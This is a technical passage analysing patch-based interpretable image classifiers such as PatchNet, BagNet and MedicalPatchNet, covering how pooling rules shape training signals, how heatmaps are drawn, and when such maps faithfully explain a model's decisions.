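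$$g_i = -\frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{P}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i}$$

The slope of the sigmoid at $s$ is $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$. Under the mean of logits, $\partial P/\partial s_i$ is $P(1-P)/n$, and dividing by $P$ gives $(1-P)/n$, which is the same for every patch. Under the mean of probabilities, each patch passes through its own sigmoid before averaging, so $\partial P/\partial s_i$ is proportional to $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is largest at $q_i = 1/2$ and approaches zero as $q_i$ nears 0 or 1. The next table applies these formulas to the image with one patch at +8 and fifteen at −1.

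| Rule | Signal for patch $i$ | Strong patch | Each weak patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | $(1-P)/n$ | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mean of probabilities | $q_i(1-q_i)/(nP)$ | 0.00007 | 0.039 |
| Maximum | $1-P$ for the top patch, otherwise 0 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r=1$ | $(1-P)\,e^{r s_i}/\sum_j e^{r s_j}$ | 0.005 | 0.0000007 |
| Noisy-or | $q_i(1-P)/P$ | 0.000003 | 0.0000008 |

Suppose the image is a melanoma, the strong patch shows one sign of it, and one of the weak patches shows another sign that the network has yet to learn. Both averages still score the image too low, so training raises the scores of all the weak patches. Training on benign images then lowers the scores of ordinary skin again, but not of the patch with the second sign. Under the maximum, the image already scores above 0.999, and the second sign receives no training signal. Even if the image scored badly, training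 would correct only the top patch.

Averaging tends to find many features of a class, while taking the maximum tends to find one. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* describes this problem with the maximum in sound recordings: an event may occur several times, but only one moment receives an error signal, so the model can easily miss the other occurrences. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares the same rules outside imaging, adds that giving all the credit to a single item can make training unstable. It also criticizes averaging because uniform weights do not separate relevant items from irrelevant ones.

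The contrast is weaker over a whole collection of images. The top patch may show one sign in one image and a different sign in the next, and because all patches share one network, a model trained with the maximum can learn both. However, this training does not push the model to learn a sign that always appears alongside a stronger one.

The maximum also restricts a patch model more than it restricts other networks. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions* points out that a convolutional or recurrent network can carry the training signal from one moment of a recording to others, because the score at that moment also depends on them. A patch classifier's score depends only on the patch, so the training signal does not reach the rest of the image.

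*Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes the mean as giving all items equal responsibility. This holds for PatchNet's probabilities but not for the logits behind them. In the table, averaging the probabilities gives a weak patch almost 600 times the signal of the strong one. This helps when the strong patch is right, because training then focuses on the patches that are still undecided. But a patch with a true sign of the disease and a logit of −8 receives as little signal as the patch at +8, so the network is slow to correct this confident error.

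According to *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions*, average pooling tends to overestimate the size of objects and max pooling tends to underestimate it. This is probably because an average can approach 1 only if most patches score high, so training on positive images raises the scores of an object's surroundings along with those of the object. The maximum can approach 1 with a single high-scoring patch, so training need not raise the scores across the whole object.

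### PatchNet's convergence proof

Radhakrishnan and colleagues make a stronger claim for their average: that PatchNet is guaranteed to identify as many features of each class in an image as possible. Their proof uses images made of two kinds of patch. Shared patches appear in both classes, and class-1 patches appear only in class 1. Every class-1 image has $a$ shared patches and $b$ class-1 patches, with $a > b$, and every class-0 image has $a+b$ shared patches. If the network gives each shared patch the probability $p_0$ and each class-1 patch the probability $p_1$, the loss for one image of each class is

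$$L = -\log(1-p_0) - \log\frac{a p_0 + b p_1}{a+b}$$

Raising $p_1$ improves the score of the class-1 image and leaves the class-0 image alone. The loss therefore keeps falling until $p_1 = 1$. Raising $p_0$ helps the class-1 image and harms the class-0 image, so the optimum lies where the two effects balance:

$$\frac{1}{1-p_0} = \frac{a}{a p_0 + b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_0 = \frac{a-b}{2a}$$

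With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the shared patches get 1/3 and the class-1 patch gets 1. The heatmap correctly shows the one patch that distinguishes the classes at full brightness. The class-0 image scores 1/3, and the class-1 image scores (3 × 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Radhakrishnan and colleagues assign an image to class 1 only if its score exceeds one half, so at the optimum the model assigns every image to class 0 and is right half the time.

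Inserting the formula for $p_0$ into the class-1 image's average gives exactly 1/2 for every $a > b$, not only for the numbers in the example. So whenever class-1 patches fill less than half of the image, perfect training leaves the image's score at the threshold. The class-0 image scores lower by $b/(2a)$, which is 1/6 in the example but only 0.005 if one patch in a hundred belongs to class 1.

A cut-off between 1/3 and 1/2 would classify both example images correctly. The noisy-AND rule in *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) learns such a cut-off for each class. It passes the mean of the patch probabilities through an S-shaped curve, and training sets the curve's midpoint. A midpoint of 5/12 and a slope constant of 10 would turn PatchNet's 1/2 and 1/3 into 0.69 and 0.29. Ordinary variation between images would probably swamp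 a gap of 0.005, wherever the cut-off lay.

Averaging logits avoids the problem in this example, because a logit has no upper limit. If the class-1 patch has a logit of +35 and the shared patches have −5, the two images have average logits of +5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. The rarer the class-1 patches are in an image, the larger their logits must be to outweigh the rest.

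### The white-square experiment

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the formula on artificial images of 128 by 128 pixels. Class 0 was entirely black, and class 1 had a white square of 64 by 64 pixels in the upper left corner. They trained PatchNet on 17-pixel patches placed 17 pixels apart. For the prediction, they counted one patch per pixel and treated 4,096 of the 16,384 patches as white. With these counts, the formula predicts 1/3 for black patches and 1 for white ones. The trained network gave 0.333 and 0.982.

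The shortfall from 1 is unsurprising, because a sigmoid only approaches 1 and the training signal weakens as it gets closer. But the shortfall is enough to change the decision. With three black patches for every white one, these scores average 0.495, just under the threshold.

The pixel count alone can't explain how close the match is for the black patches, because the network trained on a coarser grid on which some patches straddle the edge of the square. Those patches also occur only in class 1, so their optimum is also 1. If the grid extended slightly past the image border to make 8 by 8 patches, 16 of the 64 touch the square and the prediction is again 1/3. If the grid had only the 49 patches that fit inside the image, the prediction is 0.26. In either case, the experiment confirms the calculation only for data that meet the proof's assumptions almost perfectly.

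The black patches look the same in both classes and carry no evidence, yet their value depends on how much of a class-1 image the white square fills:

| Share of class-1 patches in a class-1 image | Optimal score of a shared patch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.17 |
| 50% or more | 0 |

In PatchNet's grey-scale maps, bright means class 1 and dark means class 0. A patch that favours neither class can appear mid-grey in one dataset and black in another. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect features shared by both classes to score roughly 0.5, but their formula supports this only when class-1 features are rare. When lesion-free skin came out black in their melanoma maps, they concluded that the network had learned normal skin as a feature of the benign class. They may be right, but skin common to both classes would also turn black if the signs of melanoma filled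 half the area of the malignant images.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof relies on three assumptions: each patch contains a single feature, class-1 features never occur in class 0, and training reaches the optimum. All three are doubtful for real images.

A 31-pixel patch of a cell nucleus can easily contain more than one texture, and so can a patch that straddles the border of a skin lesion. The network gives the whole patch one score, and the proof does not cover how that score is divided among the features in the patch.

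Classes also share features. One of the photographs of cracked surfaces contained a region that looked perforated, and PatchNet, CAM and Grad-CAM all highlighted it as perforations. Condensed DNA, a sign of the fibrocystic cells that PatchNet learned to recognise, also occurs in normal cells, but less. Such overlaps are common in everyday photographs too. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet recognises flamingos by their beaks, which makes them easy to confuse with storks, and grooms by the transition from suit to neck, which appears in many other classes.

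The calculation extends to a feature that occurs in both classes. Suppose each image has ten patches. A class-1 image has one patch of a kind found only in class 1, three patches with dark streaks and six plain ones, while a class-0 image has two streaked patches and eight plain ones. At the optimum, the plain patches score 1/6 and the streaked patches score 1, the same as the patch unique to class 1. Patches that never occur in class 0 and patches that are only somewhat more common in class 1 can therefore look equally bright on the map.

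Radhakrishnan and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for 1,000 passes through the data, or as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. Either rule can end training before the training loss reaches its minimum. With 11-pixel patches, the cell network ended with a training loss of 0.439, close to the toy example's 0.549 at its optimum (the average of $-\log\frac{2}{3}$ and $-\log\frac{1}{2}$). One cannot tell from such a loss alone whether a network has found every feature.

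Part of the guarantee still holds. If a feature occurs only in class 1 and the network can score it separately, raising its score always lowers the training loss, however rare the feature is. But the same is true of the mean of logits, log-sum-exp and noisy-or, because all of these rise with every patch score. Only the maximum does not depend on patches below the top one. The other rules differ in how strongly they push on a weak patch's score. In the example above, the push is about 0.0000007 for log-sum-exp and about 0.04 for either average. The practical advantage of averaging is that training keeps pushing the network strongly to find further features.

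The maps of perforated surfaces are consistent with this. In one example, PatchNet highlighted every hole, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the outermost ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues infer that the whole-image network relied on global context. This is only one image, though, and Grad-CAM's coarser grid may explain part of the difference.

### Penalising dense maps

A rule that rewards every bit of evidence can produce crowded maps. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, trained BagNet on retinal photographs and found positive and negative values all over the image, including in regions of no clinical interest. To thin out the map, they added an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all patch scores, to the loss:

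$$\text{Loss} = \text{CE} + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} |A_c^{ij}|$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $A_c^{ij}$ is the patch score for class $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the patch scores are part of the model, the penalty changes what the model relies on, whereas thinning out a finished heatmap would change only how the heatmap looks.

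The penalty pulls every non-zero score towards zero with the same force $\lambda$, whatever its size, so a score stays away from zero only if it helps classification enough to outweigh the penalty. Scores that cancel out are the easiest to shrink, because a patch at +3 and another at −3 add nothing to the average but add $6\lambda$ to the penalty. One patch at +10 adds the same penalty as ten at +1, so the penalty does not in itself favour a few strong patches over many weak ones.

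Even a small $\lambda$ has a large effect because averaging divides the training signal among many patches. A 512-pixel photograph has about 3,600 patches when they are 33 pixels wide and placed 8 pixels apart. The signal per patch is then $(1-P)/3600$, where $P$ is the image's score for the correct class. In the model for detecting whether a patient needs referral to a specialist, $\lambda$ was 0.00005, and the signal falls below this once $P$ exceeds about 0.82. Above that score, the image alone raises a patch score less than the penalty lowers it. Djoumessi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by hand, as the highest value that did not reduce performance on the validation images too much.

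Djoumessi and colleagues applied the same penalty in the 2025 retinal hybrid, which adds self-attention to BagNet. The table compares the two models without the penalty (dense) and with it (sparse).

| Model and task | Measure | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, referral for retinopathy | Share of cases found | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| BagNet, referral for retinopathy | AUROC | 0.957 | 0.937 |
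| BagNet, five grades of retinopathy | Kappa | 0.830 | 0.780 |
| Hybrid, five grades of retinopathy | Kappa | 0.838 | 0.809 |
| Hybrid, macular degeneration | Kappa | 0.895 | 0.905 |

The hybrid's kappa fell by 0.029 on retinopathy and rose slightly on macular degeneration, though that gain may be due to chance. BagNet lost more. Its accuracy over the five grades fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, but the dense model recognised 52% of the severe cases, while the sparse model recognised none and graded about 95% of them as moderate. For the most advanced grade, the share of cases recognised fell from 43% to 22%. These two grades make up only 3% and 1% of the images, so missing them hardly affects overall accuracy, but these patients need treatment most urgently.

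Djoumessi and colleagues first attributed the failure to the larger lesions of the late stages, which small patches capture poorly. Patch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the dense BagNet uses the same patches and recognised half of the severe cases. In their work on the hybrid, they again found that higher sparsity often led to missed late stages, and pointed to how rare those stages are in the training data. This explanation fits the effect of the penalty better, because a score that helps in only 3% of the images has few chances to offset the penalty it adds.

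In return, the sparse model's positive patches were more reliable. In 15 photographs where an eye specialist had marked the lesions, 79% of these patches contained a lesion, compared with 22% of the dense BagNet's.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the sparse BagNet in a study with ophthalmologists, this time to detect retinopathy from its mildest stage. The sparse BagNet had an AUROC of 0.904 and found 71% of the cases, while ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.935 and found 76%. The comparison did not include a dense BagNet, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the sparsity penalty and how much from the small patches.

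They chose not to measure what share of the lesions the map finds, reasoning that a diagnosis does not require all of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, however, wanted to show the doctor all the relevant features. The sparse BagNet's active regions seemed to be mostly a subset of those in the dense map, so a blank area in a sparse map may still contain a lesion that the model did not need for its decision.

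## Turning patch scores into a picture

A patch model gives every patch a number for each class. Turning these numbers into a picture requires choosing, for example, how densely to place the patches and which colour represents zero. These choices don't change the classifier's decision, but they can change how precise and how strong the same evidence looks.

### One score for every pixel

Radhakrishnan and colleagues draw PatchNet's map as follows, here for a patch 21 pixels wide:

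1. Add a border of zeros, 10 pixels wide, around the image, so that a patch can be centred on any pixel.
2. Cut out the patch centred on the first pixel and compute its score.
3. Write the score into an empty map of the same size as the image, at the position of the centre pixel.
4. Move the patch by the stride, which is one pixel here, and repeat until every pixel has a value.

With a stride of one pixel, an image of 128 by 128 pixels needs 16,384 patches. A stride of four would need only 1,024, but the resulting 32 by 32 map would have to be enlarged. The stride used to draw the heatmap can differ from the one used in training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for example, trained one network on 15-pixel patches spaced three pixels apart in the photographs of cracks and perforations.

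The network processes the zeros in the border as black pixels in the image. When a 21-pixel patch is centered on a corner pixel, only 121 of its 441 pixels come from the photograph. The texture network had learned to treat dark connected areas as perforations, so a black border could add evidence for that class along the edges. Omitting the padding prevents this but shrinks the map to 108 by 108 values.

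### Averaging overlapping patches

Instead of writing each score at one pixel, software can give each pixel the mean score of all patches that cover it. If $c(x,y)$ is the score of the patch centred on pixel $(x,y)$ and $q$ is the patch width, the averaged map at stride one is

$$A(x,y) = \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_{u,v=-(q-1)/2}^{(q-1)/2} c(x+u,\,y+v)$$

Averaging the scores of all patches that cover a pixel gives a moving average of the first map. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this and mention that the maps came out less smooth. That would be odd at stride one, because a moving average cannot increase the largest jump between neighbouring pixels. They may have averaged patches from a coarser grid, where the value jumps wherever a patch begins or ends.

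Wienholt and colleagues average too, and for the sake of smoothness. MedicalPatchNet's tiles do not overlap, so its basic map consists of 64 uniform squares. To soften them, Wienholt and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels, score the new tiles, and repeat this for every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts. They then average the maps. With patch width $p$ and an offset of $o$ pixels between shifts, this takes $(p/o)^2$ passes through the network. For 64-pixel tiles on a 512-pixel X-ray, the cost rises quickly (patches that only the padding adds are left out):

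| Offset | Passes | Patches scored |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 1 | 64 |
| 32 pixels | 4 | 256 |
| 8 pixels | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 pixel | 4,096 | 262,144 |

At an offset of one pixel, each pixel occupies every possible position within a tile, so its value is the mean score of all patches that cover it. Except at the borders, this is the averaging that PatchNet rejected. The two conclusions do not really conflict, because Wienholt and colleagues compared the averaged map with a map of 64 squares, whereas PatchNet's alternative already had a separate score at every pixel.

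MedicalPatchNet still bases its decision on the 64 unshifted tiles, so nearly all the scores used to make its smoothest map come from patches that did not affect the decision.

### A value at every pixel is not pixel precision

Suppose a lesion is 5 pixels wide and the patches are 21 pixels wide. Along each axis, a patch contains the whole lesion at 21 − 5 + 1 = 17 centre positions and overlaps it at 21 + 5 − 1 = 25. In two dimensions, these become 17 × 17 and 25 × 25 positions. If the network responds to any part of the lesion, the map shows a blob 25 pixels wide, which is five times the lesion's width and 25 times its area.

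A smaller stride gives this blob a finer outline but does not shrink it or separate neighbouring lesions. The blobs of two such lesions remain joined until at least 21 pixels of clear skin lie between the lesions. The patch adds the same 20 pixels to the width of any lesion, so large lesions are enlarged proportionally less. A lesion 60 pixels wide produces a blob 80 pixels wide.

Averaging widens the blob but puts its peak on the lesion. If an idealised network scores a patch 1 when it contains the whole 5-pixel lesion and 0 otherwise, PatchNet's procedure gives a flat square of 17 by 17 pixels, which doesn't show where inside it the lesion lies. The averaged map spreads over 37 by 37 pixels, but its highest values fall exactly on the lesion's 5 by 5 pixels, because only those lie in all 289 of the patches that score 1.

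Real networks produce uneven blobs rather than flat squares. PatchNet has a learned weight for every position within the patch, so its score can change as the lesion moves from the middle of the patch to the edge. A bright point inside the blob may therefore be some pixels away from the lesion, where the lesion's position within the patch gives the highest score.

Larger patches can also make a map noisier. In a melanoma experiment on images of 128 by 170 pixels, Radhakrishnan and colleagues got noisier maps from 31-pixel patches at a stride of 10 than from 15-pixel patches at a stride of 5. They attributed the noise to training on patches with little overlap, but the overlap was about two thirds of the patch width in both cases. Without padding, each image yields about 140 of the larger patches and 740 of the smaller ones, so the smaller number of training patches may be the better explanation.

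### What the colours stand for

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so PatchNet can map them directly to shades from black to white. MedicalPatchNet's logits can be positive or negative, so Wienholt and colleagues use a signed scale, with positive logits in red, negative ones in blue and values near zero in light grey or white. They describe the averaging as a vote in which a patch with a logit near zero abstains.

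A patch with no evidence for or against a finding does not always score zero, even though zero adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a finding occurs in 2% of the training images, and an X-ray contains nothing that bears on it either way. A well-calibrated model should give this X-ray a probability of 2%, which corresponds to an average logit of −3.9. Its patches would then be blue although none of them contains evidence against the finding, so an even blue tint may just mean that the finding is rare.

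Zero need not be the decision threshold either. For each label, Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images. If that threshold is below a probability of 0.5, the model can classify an X-ray as positive even when its map is mostly blue.

Many programs stretch each map to the full colour range by computing $(v - \min)/(\max - \min)$ for every value $v$. A map with logits from −0.2 to 0.3 then spans the same colours as one with logits from −4 to 6, though the first contains little evidence for or against the class. Stretching also changes which colour represents zero. If all logits lie between 1 and 6, the patch at 1 gets the colour meant for the strongest evidence against the class. A scale that is fixed for all images and symmetric about zero avoids both problems, but it makes some maps very pale.

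In a second version of their map, Wienholt and colleagues multiply every patch logit by the image's probability for the class. A patch logit of +4 becomes 3.6 if the image's probability is 0.9, and 0.2 if it is 0.05. On a fixed colour scale, this fades the map of any finding to which the model gives a low probability. They describe it as adding a limited degree of global context. A patch's colour therefore no longer depends on that patch alone.

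Within one image and one class, the scaling multiplies every pixel by the same positive number, so the brightest pixel should stay where it is. But for support devices such as tubes, the brightest pixel fell inside the region radiologists marked in 67% of cases with the raw logits and 41% with the scaled ones. Some other step must have differed between the two versions, perhaps rounding or the way the maps were handled.

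The strength of a colour seems to matter fairly little for BagNet. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit above a threshold with one and every other with zero, then averaged as before. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy was within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. With several hundred patches per photograph, counting the patches above the threshold comes close to adding up their logits. This result is for accuracy over the whole collection, and the prediction for a single image may still depend on one very strong patch.

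### Why one class map is not enough under softmax

BagNet's softmax gives its class maps a freedom that the colours cannot show. Let $s_i^c$ be the logit of patch $i$ for class $c$, and add a number $b_i$ to the logits of that patch for all classes at once. Every class average then rises by the same amount $\bar b$, the mean of the $b_i$, and softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+\bar b}}{\sum_j e^{S_j+\bar b}} = \frac{e^{\bar b}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{\bar b}\sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_c$$

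An example with two patches and two classes subtracts 3 from both logits of patch A and adds 3 to both logits of patch B:

| | Cat, before | Dog, before | Cat, after | Dog, after | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The probability of "cat" is 0.62 both before and after the change, but the brightest patch in the cat map moves from A to B. The last column doesn't change, and it shows that A favours "cat" while B favours "dog".

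The number $b_i$ can be any function of the patch's content, so a second network could give the same predictions as the first on every image and have an entirely different cat map. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks. The map that training produces depends on things like the starting weights. A penalty on the absolute values of the patch scores, such as the one Djoumessi and colleagues used to make their retinal maps sparser, narrows the choice. With five classes, the penalty is smallest when $b_i$ makes the median of the patch's five logits zero.

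The difference between two class maps, $s_i^c - s_i^d$, avoids this problem because $b_i$ cancels. Its mean over the patches is $S_c - S_d$, which determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Subtracting each patch's average over all classes also removes $b_i$ and gives one map per class. A sigmoid model such as MedicalPatchNet needs neither step, because its single logit is already a comparison between "yes" and "no", and adding a number to one patch's score changes the result.

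For misclassified photographs, Brendel and Bethge show the maps for the true and the predicted class side by side. In one photograph, lettering on a miniskirt leads BagNet to predict "book jacket". Subtracting one map from the other would show directly which patches favoured the wrong class over the true one.

### From where to what

A patch map shows which patches gave evidence for a class, but not which features inside them produced the score. A red square on an X-ray may contain a rib, a vessel and the edge of a tube, any of which could have contributed. Wienholt and colleagues list among their model's limitations that the classifier remains a black box within each patch.

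Radhakrishnan and colleagues show part of what PatchNet computes internally by drawing a separate map for each of the 64 values that enter its last layer. In a network they trained to tell human from mouse connective tissue cells, one map showed the nuclei as dark ovals and highlighted the bright spots typical of mouse nuclei, though they had never given the network any outlines. But someone has to look through all 64 maps to find one like this. And because they stretch each map to the full grey range, a striking pattern may have almost no weight in the decision.

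Looking at many images at once reveals more than looking at one. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet associates fingers with a tench by collecting the highest-scoring patches from all of ImageNet's validation photographs. For each class, they show one row of the top seven patches from photographs with that label and a second row of the top seven from all other photographs. The first row shows which features the model uses to recognize the class, such as the text on a book jacket. The second shows where relying on those features leads to mistakes, such as text from websites.

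Such a gallery shows only the seven top-scoring patches for a class. These are a tiny fraction of the patches BagNet scores, and most of the evidence may come from weaker patches that look different. The viewer also has to guess which shared features matter. The tench patches contain both fingers and a greenish background, but the gallery does not show whether BagNet needs both. The softmax problem also applies here, since a patch can rank high for "tench" because its logits are high for every class. Ranking patches by how far their tench logit exceeds their average logit across all classes would remove that effect.

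### Prototype models

Prototype models build the comparison with example patches into the classifier. ProtoPNet, the first of them, learns a set of vectors called prototypes and measures how close each cell of the network's last grid comes to each prototype. If $d$ is the squared distance between the two, the similarity is

$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. The similarity is about 0.69 at $d=1$ and 0.11 at $d=9$. The highest similarity anywhere in the image becomes the prototype's score, and a linear layer turns these scores into logits. To make a prototype visible, ProtoPNet replaces its vector with that of the nearest training patch. It can then show that patch beside the matching part of a new image.

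*This actually looks like that* argues that ProtoPNet's pictures do not match its computation. ProtoPNet draws a box around the region most similar to a prototype, but the feature-map cell behind that box has a receptive field that covers most of the image. The paper's own model, Proto-BagNet, compares prototypes with BagNet's 33-pixel patches instead, so the displayed patch contains everything the network compared with the prototype. It has five prototypes for drusen and five for healthy retina. Each prototype contributes the average score of its five best matches in the scan, and only to its own class.

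An ophthalmologist who saw the five drusen prototypes without their surroundings could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen" or as drusen with a thinning of the cell layer above. All five came from regions that experts had marked as drusen. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to five patches and a disease with an easily recognisable sign. The prototypes also reduced accuracy somewhat. On 498 test scans, Proto-BagNet made about 16 errors, compared with about 6 for a BagNet without prototypes.

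*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, addresses a different weakness, which is that a prototype may stand for several things at once. In the paper's example, children in a drawing are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A model trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" can learn one prototype for both sun and dog, because nothing in the labels separates them. PIP-Net therefore learns first without labels, from pairs of altered versions of the same image, for instance with different colours. Training rewards it for assigning matching patches to the same prototype.

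To classify an image, PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, taken from its best match in the image. For each class, it multiplies these scores by the class's weights and adds up the results. If a class gives an ear pattern a weight of 6 and an eye pattern a weight of 4, presence scores of 0.9 and 1.0 produce a class score of 9.4. No weight is negative and there is no softmax at this stage, so a class score of zero means that PIP-Net detected none of the prototypes that count towards that class. When PIP-Net identified bird species, about four prototypes on average contributed to the predicted class.

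Nauta and colleagues tested whether each prototype stands for one thing by checking how many of its ten best-matching patches contained the same bird part, such as the eye or a wing. On test images, the average share was 93% for PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt network, 65% for PIP-Net with a ResNet-50, and 46% for ProtoPNet.

PIP-Net is less exact about location. Its grid is finer than usual, 28 by 28 cells with ResNet-50, but by the receptive field formula each cell still has a field more than 230 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. The small patches it displays may therefore look alike to a person while the network also uses their surroundings. Proto-BagNet rules out this use of the surroundings. PIP-Net also detects only whether a pattern is present, not how often it occurs, whereas BagNet adds up the evidence from every occurrence.

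Neither ProtoPNet nor PIP-Net worked when Wienholt and colleagues trained them on chest X-rays with the default settings. ProtoPNet's average AUROC was 0.502, about chance, and PIP-Net gave usable results for only two of the 14 labels. The researchers suspect that the training methods assume one label per image, while an X-ray often shows several findings. PIP-Net probably also had a technical fault, because its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all exactly zero for the other 12 labels, and even a model that always gives the same answer would be right on some images.

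## When a patch heatmap explains the decision, and when it does not

It usually takes an experiment to find out whether a heatmap is faithful, but for patch models we can also argue from how they work. Wienholt and colleagues argue that in MedicalPatchNet, the patches do not communicate until the model averages their logits, so information from a patch can affect the prediction only through that patch's logit, which the map shows. This argument requires locality, completeness and independence, and several models that come with their own heatmaps lack at least one of these properties.

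### The argument from construction

Locality means a patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch. Without it, a bright spot on the map may be caused by something elsewhere in the image. Completeness means the values in the map add up to the image's class score, so the map leaves out no part of the score. Independence means changing one patch does not change the contributions of the others.

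A model that averages patch logits has all three. If $f$ is the network that scores the patches, patch $i$ contributes $m_i = f(x_i)/n$ and the image's score is

$$S = \sum_i m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i)$$

Suppose someone replaces the content of patch $j$, turning $x_j$ into $x_j'$. All the other terms stay the same and cancel, which leaves

$$S' - S = \frac{f(x_j') - f(x_j)}{n}$$

In MedicalPatchNet, which uses 64 tiles, replacing a tile that scores 6.4 with one that scores −1.6 lowers the image's logit by 8/64, or 0.125, whatever the other 63 tiles show. The map therefore describes the decision on this image and can also be used to predict how edits would change it. That prediction requires the score of the new content, which may not be zero even for a black tile.

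Only the basic 64-square map in MedicalPatchNet has all three properties. Multiplying the logits by the image's probability breaks locality, and averaging over shifted patches breaks completeness.

BagNet's patches overlap, so changes to an image are guaranteed to have independent effects only when they are far enough apart. With patches 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, most pixels lie in 16 to 25 patches, and changing one pixel can change all of their scores. Brendel and Bethge state that when changes lie more than one patch width apart, their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Closer changes can fall within one patch, where the network may combine them in any way. For example, covering one eye of a dog might hardly lower a patch's score while the other eye is visible, but covering both might lower it a lot.

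Brendel and Bethge also tested how far ordinary networks treat parts of an image independently. They divided photographs into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of the single replacements add up to the effect of replacing all the squares together. In VGG-16, the sum and the joint effect correlated well once the squares were larger than about 30 pixels. The correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks. A network can therefore treat image parts approximately independently without being designed to.

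PatchNet averages probabilities, so its map adds up to the image's probability instead of a logit. Under noisy-or, the image's probability $P$ and the patch probabilities $q_i$ satisfy $\log(1-P) = \sum_i \log(1-q_i)$, so a map of $-\log(1-q_i)$ would be complete and independent, although the $q_i$ themselves do not add up to $P$. Under the maximum, patch contributions are not independent. If the two highest patches score 5.0 and 4.9, the second patch contributes nothing until the top patch is covered, and then it determines the whole score.

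Even when all three properties hold, the heatmap explains the decision only at the resolution of the patches. A model with a single patch the size of the image has all three properties, but its map is one uniform square. A faithful map can also fail to reveal a cause that affects the whole image. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of image processing specific to one manufacturer's X-ray machines. It changes contrast and texture throughout the image, which affects all patches alike and tints the map evenly, so the viewer cannot tell what the model relied on.

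### Maps that add up but are not local

Class activation mapping (CAM) is complete, because the logit is the mean of the map, but on a deep network it isn't local. A cell in the last grid of ResNet-50 has a receptive field wider than the usual input, so the network could detect a chest tube near the shoulder and raise the values of cells near the diaphragm. The mean of the map would still equal the logit. Brendel and Bethge raise this objection to CAM, saying it is unclear how a heatmap over the network's internal grid relates to the pixels.

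The same objection applies to *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025), which turns CAM into a built-in explanation. It removes the average pooling near the end of an ordinary network, applies the classifier at every cell of the last grid, and averages the resulting class scores. ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so this change only swaps the order of two linear operations. The new network therefore computes the same function as the old one, and its map is the CAM map.

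An ordinary ResNet-50 and its Soft-CAM version can represent exactly the same classifiers, so any difference in their accuracy must come from training or chance. Both scored 89.9% on retinal photographs. On chest X-rays, the ordinary network scored 95.3% and the Soft-CAM version 94.2%. VGG-16 ends in several layers, and running them at each cell before averaging changes the function the network computes. Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 90.7% to 91.5% on the retinal photographs and from 95.2% to 95.7% on the X-rays.

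Soft-CAM adds control over the map during training. Djoumessi and Berens used an L1 penalty to make the maps sparser. They used a ridge (squared) penalty to keep many small values, which suits findings that cover large areas, such as pneumonia. Neither penalty makes the map local, because each cell can still draw on a large part of the image. The evidence maps therefore strictly represent the contributions of cells, not of individual input regions as Djoumessi and Berens describe them.

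Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, in *B-cos Networks*, carry completeness down to single pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos unit has weights of length one and outputs

$$\|x\|\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big)$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ measures how well input and weights point in the same direction. For $B$ above 1, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that match its weights. One can rewrite it as an ordinary weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. A whole network of such units then reduces to $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, and the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the logit.

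The weights $W(x)$ depend on the entire image, however, so changing one pixel changes the contributions of others. For example, suppose a single unit has $B = 2$ and weights (1, 0), and its input is two pixels with values 3 and 4. The input has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The first pixel contributes all of this and the second contributes 0, yet setting the second pixel to zero raises the output to 3.

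Completeness alone is also not enough to make an explanation useful. Böhle and colleagues point out that a linear transform accurately summarises an ordinary ReLU network for any given input too, but such transforms are hard to interpret and generally do poorly in quantitative tests. Beyond completeness, B-cos aims to make the weights resemble the patterns that matter for the task.

### Attention weights

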